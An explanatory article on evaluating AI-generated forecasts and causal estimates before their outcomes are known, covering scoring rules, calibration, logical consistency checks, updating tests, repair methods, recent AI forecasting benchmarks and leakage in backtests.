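# Checking AI forecasts and causal claims before their outcomes are known

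## What a forecast or causal claim leaves unproved when it is made

A forecast gives a probability for something nobody knows yet, such as a 30% chance of a recession next year. A causal estimate is how much an outcome would change if somebody did something, such as a 10% drop in deaths from adopting a policy. Governments, firms and hospitals act on both kinds of claim long before anyone can know whether the claims were right. Statisticians, meteorologists and psychologists have developed ways to judge such claims, some of which don't require knowing the outcome. These methods are needed more now that AI systems produce both kinds of claim in minutes, and the recipient may have little to judge one by besides a number and a fluent rationale.

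A certificate is evidence that is easy to check and enough to prove an answer correct when it is given. For example, if a computer returns 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, without knowing how the computer found them or how often it makes mistakes. Nobody can provide a certificate for the 30% forecast when it is made.

Waiting a year to see whether the recession comes provides only modest evidence about the 30% forecast. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If the recession comes, the forecaster may still have been exactly right. But a recession was twice as likely under a rival's forecast of 60%, so someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour the rival by two to one. If the recession doesn't come, the same reasoning (0.7 against 0.4) favours the first forecaster by 1.75 to one.

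*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) calls the probabilities of one-time events "fundamentally unknowable", but proves that people can contest them. If two models of the same data disagree substantially, people can use the data to show that at least one is wrong and to improve it. Repeating this step brings the models into near agreement. The method works best when there are many similar cases, as with patients or loans, so it is less suited to recessions, which are few. Even in medicine, a patient's probability depends on the group used to calculate it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. That figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. The paper argues that comparing individual predictions cannot validate a prediction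 method. People can instead score the method over many questions.

### Scoring many forecasts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, which are coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of a recession scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the recession comes and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

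The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. The same 30% forecast scores −1.20 if there is a recession and −0.36 if there isn't. This score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform that bases its scoring on the logarithm, notes that moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong.

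Both rules are proper: a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the true probability is q and she states p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. If q is 0.3, an honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.21, while stating either 0.1 or 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.25. Some plausible rules don't reward honesty this way. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that if the penalty is the absolute difference between probability and outcome, the best policy is to say 0% when you believe the chance is below half and 100% when you believe it is above.

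The term q(1 − q) also makes raw Brier scores hard to interpret. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that a perfect forecaster should expect a score of 0.09 on events with a 10% chance and 0.25 on events with a 50% chance, so a lower score may only reflect easier questions. An error of ten percentage points adds just 0.01 to the expected score. In Hoessly's simulations with 300 events, perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.167, and 95% of runs fell between 0.144 and 0.190. For forecasts with random errors of up to 20 points, the median was 0.179 and the range was 0.156 to 0.203. Scoring two forecasters on the same questions removes much of this noise, but distinguishing a good forecaster from a fairly good one still takes many questions.

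A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives probability p happen in a share p of cases. If she says 30% on 200 occasions, about 60 of those events should happen; if 100 do, her 30% is too low. Calibration is useful, but it is weak evidence of knowledge. If recessions began in one year out of eight, someone who said 12.5% every year would be calibrated without being able to distinguish one year from another. A low Brier score does not guarantee calibration. A forecaster who gives 0% to events that happen 2% of the time gets an excellent score of 0.02, even though she understates the risk every time.

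### The world nobody observes

A causal estimate cannot be checked directly even after the outcome is known. Suppose a city adopts a policy estimated to cut deaths by 10%, and 900 people die. The estimate implies that 1,000 would have died without the policy. Officials can count the 900 deaths, but no one can observe how many people would have died if the city had not adopted the policy.

Researchers therefore use other people or places to estimate what would have happened otherwise. A randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups differ at the start only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. An observational study examines people or units whose treatment the researcher did not assign. Such studies are prone to confounding, a difference between the groups, other than the treatment, that affects the outcome.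 For example, cities with the policy might have 90 deaths per 100,000 residents while cities without it have 100, which matches the claimed 10% reduction. The policy may still have had no effect if the adopting cities are richer and already had 90 deaths per 100,000 before they adopted it.

Confounding can affect forecasts too. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers the question, posed in 2025, of whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The right answer may be yes because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then persists. In that case, the answer is no evidence of how a Democratic victory affects the economy. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, is testing AI systems on causal questions in the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change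 one thing and compare the outcomes, which they can't do with real policies.

### Fixing the claim before checking it

The forecast "a recession next year" is too vague to check. In 2022 the first published figures showed US output falling for two quarters in a row, which meets one popular definition of a recession, but the committee that officially dates American recessions never declared one. A usable question needs exact wording and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding its answer. These must specify the country, whose declaration or which data release will be used, and the deadline. For a causal claim about deaths, the wording must also specify which people are counted, over what period, and compared with what alternative.

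The standard prompt that Metaculus gives its bots is a reasonable template. It includes the question, background, resolution criteria, fine print, a news summary and today's date. The date matters because forecasts made in January and November are based on different information.

The recipient should also record the exact model, its settings and its sources of information. In Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison, bots with the same prompt and news service averaged 11.32 points with GPT-5.1 on a high reasoning setting, 8.62 with the newer GPT-5.2 on the same setting and 6.47 with GPT-5.2 on its default setting. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking may be due to chance, but it would still be rash to assume that one version's record applies to another.

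Finally, someone other than the forecaster should hold a time-stamped copy of the forecast. Language models often give different answers when asked twice, and without a copy people can later recall only the answer that proved more accurate. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, provides a public example in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It published forecasts from three AI companies with their reasoning, and readers can look up which questions have resolved, which the platform annulled and which changed after the forecasts were made.

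### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions with clear answers. The evidence comes mainly from two ongoing contests that ask about future events. This rules out leakage, where information from after the forecast date can spoil tests on past questions.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and generates the other half from data series such as share prices. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The gap between the superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were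 equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave the scores as they stood that autumn, on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 and being certain and right every time earns 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that the people in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts.

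Forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price when they answer market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries against the price they had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 on market questions with the price in the prompt and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%. These models are simpler than the leading systems, but the drop is a reason to worry about forecasts on questions that no market covers.

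Metaculus runs the other contest, FutureEval, and recruits professionals each season, so the objection about old human forecasts does not apply. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, where a point is a hundredth of a unit of logarithmic score. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so only a few specialised systems match the professionals. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems.

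These results give a recipient a reasonable starting level of trust in a top system's answer to an ordinary question. They are much weaker evidence for trusting its answer to an unusual one, and neither contest scores causal estimates.

### What passing a check is worth

Each of the available checks looks for a different fault.

| Check | Fault it can detect |
|---|---|
| Consistency of the stated probabilities | Contradictions, which would let someone win a set of bets at the forecaster's own odds whatever happens (a Dutch book) |
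| Backtest on past questions | Poor accuracy or calibration |
| Comparison of the new question with the old ones | A good record that does not carry over |
| Audit of data, code and assumptions | Wrong inputs, programming errors, a result that hangs on one doubtful assumption |
| Tests of a causal estimate | Confounding and other bias |
| Agreement among forecasters | A mistake peculiar to one of them, provided the others do not share it |

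A forecast can pass any of these checks and still be bad. How much a pass should count depends on the diagnostic ratio, which is how much more often a good forecast passes the check than a bad one does. Using this ratio requires a definition of "good". In this example, a forecast is good if its method would achieve a lower Brier score over several hundred similar questions than always quoting the historical frequency would, and bad otherwise.

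Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of good forecasts and 60% of bad ones pass a fairly easy check. The diagnostic ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If 100 good forecasts and 100 bad ones are checked, 155 pass, of which 95 are good, so a pass raises the chance that a forecast is good only from 50% to 61%. Of the 45 that fail, 5 are good, so a failure lowers the chance to 11%. Someone who began at 80%, because the system had a strong record, would move to 86% after a pass and 33% after a failure. Such a check is useful mainly for rejecting forecasts. A more demanding check is useful mainly for accepting them. If 20% of good forecasts and only 2% of bad ones pass, the ratio is 10, and a pass raises a 50% chance to 91% while a failure lowers it only to 45%. Multiplying out a factorization is the extreme case, since a wrong answer never passes. Ratios from several checks can't simply be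 multiplied together when the same bad forecasts tend to pass all of them.

A diagnostic ratio can also fall once forecasters know the check. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, which shows that a person who knows nothing about the events can use a random device to choose forecasts that are very likely to pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever happens. If a forecaster does this, the ratio falls to about 1, and passing is no evidence that the forecaster knows anything about the events. An AI developer who tunes a system until it passes a published check may unintentionally produce the same result.

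## Testing whether the forecaster's probabilities contradict each other

If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, we can tell before election day that at least one of the numbers is too high by 10 points or more, because only one party can win. A set of probabilities is consistent if they could all come from one probability distribution. A recipient can test consistency just by asking the system questions, without knowing any outcomes. It is therefore usually the first check a recipient can run, and it works as well for a forecast about 2040 as for one about next month.

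To check for contradictions, the recipient needs more than one probability from the same forecaster. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed checking language models this way in 2023 and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed even simple checks, such as comparing the probability of an event with that of its negation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) automated the method using ten rules.

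### Asking the related questions

The tester starts with the question of interest and writes others that have a fixed logical relation to it. In the table below, A is "a recession starts next year" and B is "unemployment passes 6% next year". P(B given A) is a conditional forecast, the probability of B if A happens. Conditional forecasts are hard to score if the condition never occurs, but the tester can check immediately whether they are consistent with the forecaster's other probabilities.

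| Rule | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% for a recession, 50% for no recession |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | 40% for "a recession starts", 50% for "the economy enters a recession" |
| Implication | If A implies C, P(A) ≤ P(C) | 50% that a candidate wins by at least 5 points, 40% that she wins by at least 1 |
| And | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 50% for A, 40% for B, 45% for both |
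| Or | The larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | 50% for A, 40% for B, 45% for at least one |
| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 50% for A, 40% for B, 30% for both, 70% for at least one |
| Split or | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 50% for A, 10% for B without A, 70% for at least one |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% for A, 60% for B given A, 20% for both |
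| Chained conditional | The same, with three events | 50%, then 60%, then 50%, but 30% for all three |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 70% for A given B, 55% given not B, 50% overall |

Each new question needs resolution criteria as careful as the original's. For example, "no recession by June" is not the negation of "a recession by December", so a forecaster can give both 60% without contradiction. Paleka and colleagues used one model call to write the related questions and another to reject those whose criteria did not have the intended relation. They also had a model score how relevant two questions were to each other, to avoid conditional questions about unrelated events, such as SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues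 (2026) also used a model as a judge, then read 150 of the question groups it had approved and found no errors.

The tester should ask each question in a separate chat, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones fit them, even if the earlier ones were poor. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models related questions, using ten scenarios for each of three rules. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the models contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions were asked in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one out of 30. Separate chats also match how people use these systems, since two colleagues who ask about related events will not share a chat.

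Finally, the tester compares the violation with the variation between runs. If repeated answers to one question have a standard deviation of 4 points, the sum of two answers has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so a total of 108% for an event and its negation could easily be chance. If the tester averages five answers to each question, the standard deviation of the sum falls to about 2.5 points, and 108% becomes hard to explain by chance.

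Systems differ greatly in how much of their inconsistency is random variation between runs. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B each question five times and got five identical answers in 95% of cases, so averaging helped little. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search and found that the sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 100% by about 22 points (root mean square). Averaging ten runs cut the mean squared gap by 76%, which suggests that run-to-run variation produced about 85% of it. Single answers from that system are therefore unreliable, but averaging several is a simple remedy.

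Irrelevant text in a prompt can also create contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar added notes such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to their prompts. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less consistent, and the worst increased inconsistency about tenfold. Related questions should therefore have the same background text and differ only in the event.

### Measuring a contradiction by the bets it would lose

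Checking rules one at a time can miss contradictions that appear only when several answers are combined. A result that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 covers all contradictions at once. It treats each stated probability as the price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Suppose she gives 0.6 to one candidate and 0.5 to the only other. A bettor can sell her a bet on each for a total of 1.1, and she gets back exactly 1 whoever wins, so she is certain to lose 0.1. A set of bets that guarantees her a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a finite set of stated probabilities is consistent if and only if no Dutch book against it exists.

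The "if" half makes the theorem useful as a test. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that once a search for Dutch books comes up empty, no further test of logical consistency on the same answers can find fault with them. The search is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. The tester lists every distinct way things could turn out, in enough detail to settle all the questions. Let p_i be the stated probability of event i, and let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. A bettor who stakes b_i on event i pays b_i × p_i and receives b_i if the event happens; a negative stake means that she sells the bet. Her largest guaranteed profit per unit staked is

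L = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], where Σ |b_i| ≤ 1.

The inner part is her profit in the worst outcome, and the software looks for the stakes that maximize it. The list of outcomes can become impractically long, because twenty logically unrelated yes-or-no questions have over a million combinations of answers.

In one example from their tests on share prices, Andrews and Sarkar asked the model for the probability that the next day's return, measured in standard deviations, would fall in certain ranges. The model gave 0.4000 for between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each of the narrow ranges, which costs 0.2611, and sell a third of a unit on the wide range, which brings in 0.2722. She keeps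 the difference of 0.011 whatever the return is. If it falls between −1 and 1, she collects a third of a unit on one narrow range and pays out the same amount on the wide one, and if it falls anywhere else, none of the bets pays out.

This number is also the smallest amount by which we must allow each probability to move to make the answers consistent. Raising the first two by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 gives 0.411 + 0.394 = 0.806, up to rounding. So the recipient knows that at least one of the three is wrong by at least 1.1 percentage points, though the true error may be far larger.

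Adding questions can raise L but never lower it, so a fair comparison of two forecasters requires the same set of questions. L also depends on the kind of question. With fourteen questions about one stock's next-day return, GPT-OSS-120B had an average L of 0.002, and L reached 0.01 in only 6 of 100 cases. Rounding could account for no more than 0.00005. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and added questions about both at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, L rose by a further 0.0024. When they asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can score for years, the average L was between 0.007 and 0.008, over three times the next-day average.

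Paleka and colleagues use a different unit, based on the logarithmic score. Let p be the probability stated for an event and q the probability stated for its negation. Suppose a rival replaces them with r and 1 − r, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the rival's total score on the two questions is better by log(r/p) + log(r/(1 − q)). If it doesn't, the rival gains log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) + log((1 − r)/q). The rival's best choice of r makes these two gains equal, and the guaranteed gain is then

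V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, V is 0.01, and the best r is 0.449. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is 0.01 or more, so two answers near 50% that add up to 110% just barely fail. For 0.5 and 0.51, V is only 0.0001. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss 100% by 10 points, but their V is 0.057. The larger V is reasonable because the forecaster has in effect given the negation both 1% and 11%, and someone buying insurance against it would care more about that difference than about the difference between 50% and 60%.

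### Checking how a forecast changes over time

Many forecasters update their answers as news arrives, which allows another test. A rational forecaster's probability already reflects what she expects to learn, so if she expects to say 60% next week, on average over the news that might come, she should say 60% today. The direction of her next revision should therefore be unpredictable from what she knows now.

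Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a simple test from this. They define movement as the sum of the squared revisions. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news she receives. The proof takes one line. When the forecast goes from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

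(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

Her average p′ is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. If the left-hand side is positive on average, her forecasts move back towards 50% too often, as they would if she overreacted to news and then corrected herself. A negative average means they move away from 50% too often, as they would if she underreacted to each piece of news.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 in successive weeks. Each of her three revisions is 0.3, so her movement, the sum of the squared revisions, is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. Her uncertainty fell from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09. Her movement is three times what that reduction seems to justify.

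But a rational person could have produced this path. Suppose that at 0.5 she is equally likely to get news that takes her to 0.8 or to 0.2, and that at 0.8 she has a 60% chance of learning that the event is certain and a 40% chance of falling back to 0.5. Her expected next probability always equals her current one, and she will follow the path above one time in ten (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). On other occasions she will go from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1, where the movement is 0.13 and the reduction is 0.25. The formula also shows that the path's whole excess of 0.18 comes from the single fall from 0.8 to 0.5, because 2p − 1 is zero for steps that start at 0.5.

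On a single question, only extreme swings can show that a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. They prove that if a rational forecaster starts at 50% and keeps updating until the answer is known, her movement will exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. She would have to swing by 30 points 23 times to reach that total. One question can't show that she moved too little, because a rational forecaster may make only small changes. For example, she may raise a politician's chances slightly every day because he has not yet made the blunder that would lose him the election.

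With many paths, the tester averages the excess over all revisions and divides that average by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin recommend doing this only when total movement across the data is at least 3. Since expected movement equals the starting uncertainty, that takes about 12 resolved questions that start at 50%, or 33 that start at 10%. A benchmark that repeats its questions can supply such data. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which models forecast the same events at scheduled times until the events resolve.

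Noise needs more care here than in the logical checks. If a system's answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, each revision adds 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032 to the expected excess, or about 0.1 over thirty daily updates. Expected movement for a question starting at 50% is only 0.25, so a system whose underlying updates were perfect would seem to overreact by nearly 40%. Averaging several runs each day reduces the problem. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents that choose experiments, adds an explicit correction for noise.

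Augenblick and Rabin report that forecasts from more than 3,000 people in a geopolitical tournament showed 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the two were nearly equal once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations. The test misses a lot, however. A forecaster who ignores the news and repeats the same calibrated probability until the question resolves will pass.

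*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for predictable revisions within a model's own reasoning. A second model read the reasoning and estimated the probability it supported at each stage. In 51 of 54 setups where a model reasoned alone, high starting probabilities tended to rise more than low ones, which suggests that the models' reasoning reinforced their initial estimates. On forecasting questions, setups where this tendency was stronger also had worse Brier scores. However, many of these forecasters scored about 0.25, no better than always answering 50%, so the result may not apply to current systems.

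### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles. All the questions resolved after the models' training cutoffs. For each rule, they calculated the correlation across forecasters between the average violation V and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column lists failure rates for o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length.

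| Rule | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions | Checks o1-mini failed (site / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% / 54% |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% / 18% |
| Split or | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% / 63% |
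| And with or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% / 57% |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% / 45% |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% / 48% |
| All combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of twenty between rules and scores, so luck probably contributed to it. But the two conditional rules had correlations of at least 0.69 on both sets of questions and under a second measure of violation. For negation, the most obvious rule, the correlation was positive on one set and negative on the other.

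The conditional rules may work better partly because they are harder to satisfy by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules, including negation, implication and expected evidence. She fails the conditional rule because she answers 0.5 where it requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Language models often hedge towards 50%, so a tester who uses only the easy rules may reward this fault. Adding rules doesn't completely solve the problem. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

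The combined correlations also partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues correlated the same Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam unrelated to forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency. Someone who already knows how capable two models are may therefore learn only a little more from the combined consistency score.

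Two later studies found stronger relationships. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models, including several from 2026, on their fourteen next-day questions. The rank correlation between L and the Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. L ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. L therefore distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models with 95% confidence, while the Brier score distinguished only 32. However, the questions were all of one narrow kind, and several models had training data that extended past the questions' dates. A model that reproduced share price movements from its training data would look both accurate and consistent, which would strengthen the correlation even if the model had no skill at forecasting.

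The other study, *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, is from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. It compared nine agents on 1,430 resolved questions and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy. The company used its own measure of consistency, which tests plausibility as well as logic. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are logically consistent, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, it will very probably invade Austria, which is implausible. A reviewing model looks for problems like this and revises the forecasts, and the company measures how far they move. The revisions ranged from 0.96 points per question for the most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, to 2.04 for the least accurate, built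 on Claude Sonnet 5.

This measure probably detects more real mistakes than purely logical checks do. But the reviewing model relies on its own judgement about the world when it calls a forecast implausible. If that judgement is good, agents will score well partly by agreeing with it, and the 0.85 reflects more than self-consistency. FutureSearch also reports that the best agents rarely fail the purely logical checks. This is hard to reconcile with the 22-point gaps that Yuan and colleagues found in GPT-5.1 with web search, although FutureSearch's agents use newer models and do longer research.

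All three studies compare whole systems, and their results are encouraging for someone choosing between systems. They are less useful for judging a single forecast. A serious contradiction proves an error of at least a certain size, but a pass, especially on the easy rules, should hardly change the reader's opinion of the forecast.

### Whether removing contradictions improves a forecast

A contradiction proves that at least one probability is wrong but doesn't show which one to change. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction (a projection onto the set of consistent forecasts) changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the adjustment improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast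 was exactly right, and the adjustment makes it 5 percentage points too high.

In both cases the total squared error over the two questions falls, and for geometric reasons a projection never increases that total. This guarantee applies only to the whole set of questions, but a recipient usually cares about one of them and invented the others for the test.

Paleka and colleagues tried this kind of repair with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It collects a model's probabilities for a question and some related questions, finds the consistent probabilities that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against them, and returns the one for the original question. If the model gave 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, ArbitrageForecaster would return the 0.449 calculated above. The researchers applied it to GPT-4o-mini with three of the rules, and in some versions repeated the repair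 up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the repair. They did not become reliably more consistent on other rules or reliably more accurate, so a repaired system could pass a check without predicting the future any better.

FutureSearch had more success with its plausibility repairs, which improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, but only by 0.0003 to 0.0031. The gain was statistically significant for four of the agents.

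Yuan and colleagues reported a much larger gain. For each ForecastBench question, a model other than GPT-5.1 wrote about six related ones: the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of progressively weaker claims. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question separately, giving a probability and a written rationale. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read all the probabilities and rationales together and gave a new probability for each question. The researchers had trained it on earlier questions to achieve a low Brier score, produce few contradictions, and stay close to GPT-5.1's original probabilities.

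The researchers tested it on 1,587 questions published after the smaller model's release. The Brier score fell 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and violations fell by 82 to 90%, depending on the rule. They also tested several simpler methods and versions with one part removed. In the table, "totals" means violations of the rules that require probabilities to add up to 1, and "ordering" means violations of the implication rule.

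| Method | Brier score | Totals | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No reward for consistency in training | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No rationales | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 reads the forecasts and rationales | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| GPT-5.1 sees only the questions, forecasts and rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
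| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |

Projection removed every contradiction and improved accuracy by 2.8%. The trained model without rationales improved accuracy by about as much, although it had seen the related questions and had learned from past outcomes. With the rationales, its gain more than tripled, so most of the improvement came from reading the evidence behind the probabilities. One forecast's rationale may rest on polls and another's on the economy, and a model that reads both can weigh evidence that neither forecast fully reflects.

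Consistency seems to have contributed little to accuracy. The Brier score was no worse without the reward for consistency, and reading ten rationales for the same question worked almost as well as reading rationales for related questions. Neither variant differed significantly from the full method, and neither did averaging ten runs (p = 0.21), though averaging left far more contradictions. Forcing the probabilities to agree without looking at the evidence can do harm, as it did when GPT-5.1 received only the probabilities and the consistency rules.

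A recipient who finds a contradiction can apply this without training anything. She can first average several runs to see whether the contradiction was only noise. If it remains, she can look for a fact or assumption that appears in only one of the rationales, either by reading them herself or by giving them to a capable model together with the forecasts.

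## Testing the system on past questions without giving away the answers

Probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still be far from the truth. To find out how accurate a system is, the recipient needs its record on questions with known answers. Building such a record on live questions takes months, but a backtest can produce one in an afternoon. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran a system five times on each of 400 past questions in one to three hours, for about $250. A backtest has five steps:

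1. Choose a past forecast date.
2. Select questions that were open on that date and have since resolved.
3. Restrict the system to information published before that date.
4. Run the system and record its probabilities.
5. Score them against a simple baseline on the same questions.

Investors have long tested trading rules on old share prices. A rule such as "buy companies that cost less than ten times last year's earnings" contains no information about what happened next. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out that nobody backtests human traders, because they can't forget how the Brexit referendum turned out. Language models have the same problem, because the outcome may be in their training data and they can find it on the web. Either kind of leakage can make a poor forecaster look excellent.

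### Choosing a date the model knows nothing about

The forecast date should be later than the model's training cutoff, so that the model hasn't seen the outcomes in training. The questions must also have resolved by now, which leaves a short window. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses a forecast date of 1 July 2026. The newest models tested, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, have stated cutoffs of April and June 2026 respectively, and all the questions had resolved by mid-September. The recipient can learn little from a test like this about forecasts for 2030. Even to test one-year forecasts, she would need a model whose training ended more than a year ago, and it would probably be worse than the one she uses.

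Stated cutoffs are only approximate. Companies publish them to warn users that later information may be missing, and the final stages of training may use newer text. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When told its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The standing instructions that a company adds to every chat can also reveal later information. Those for Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

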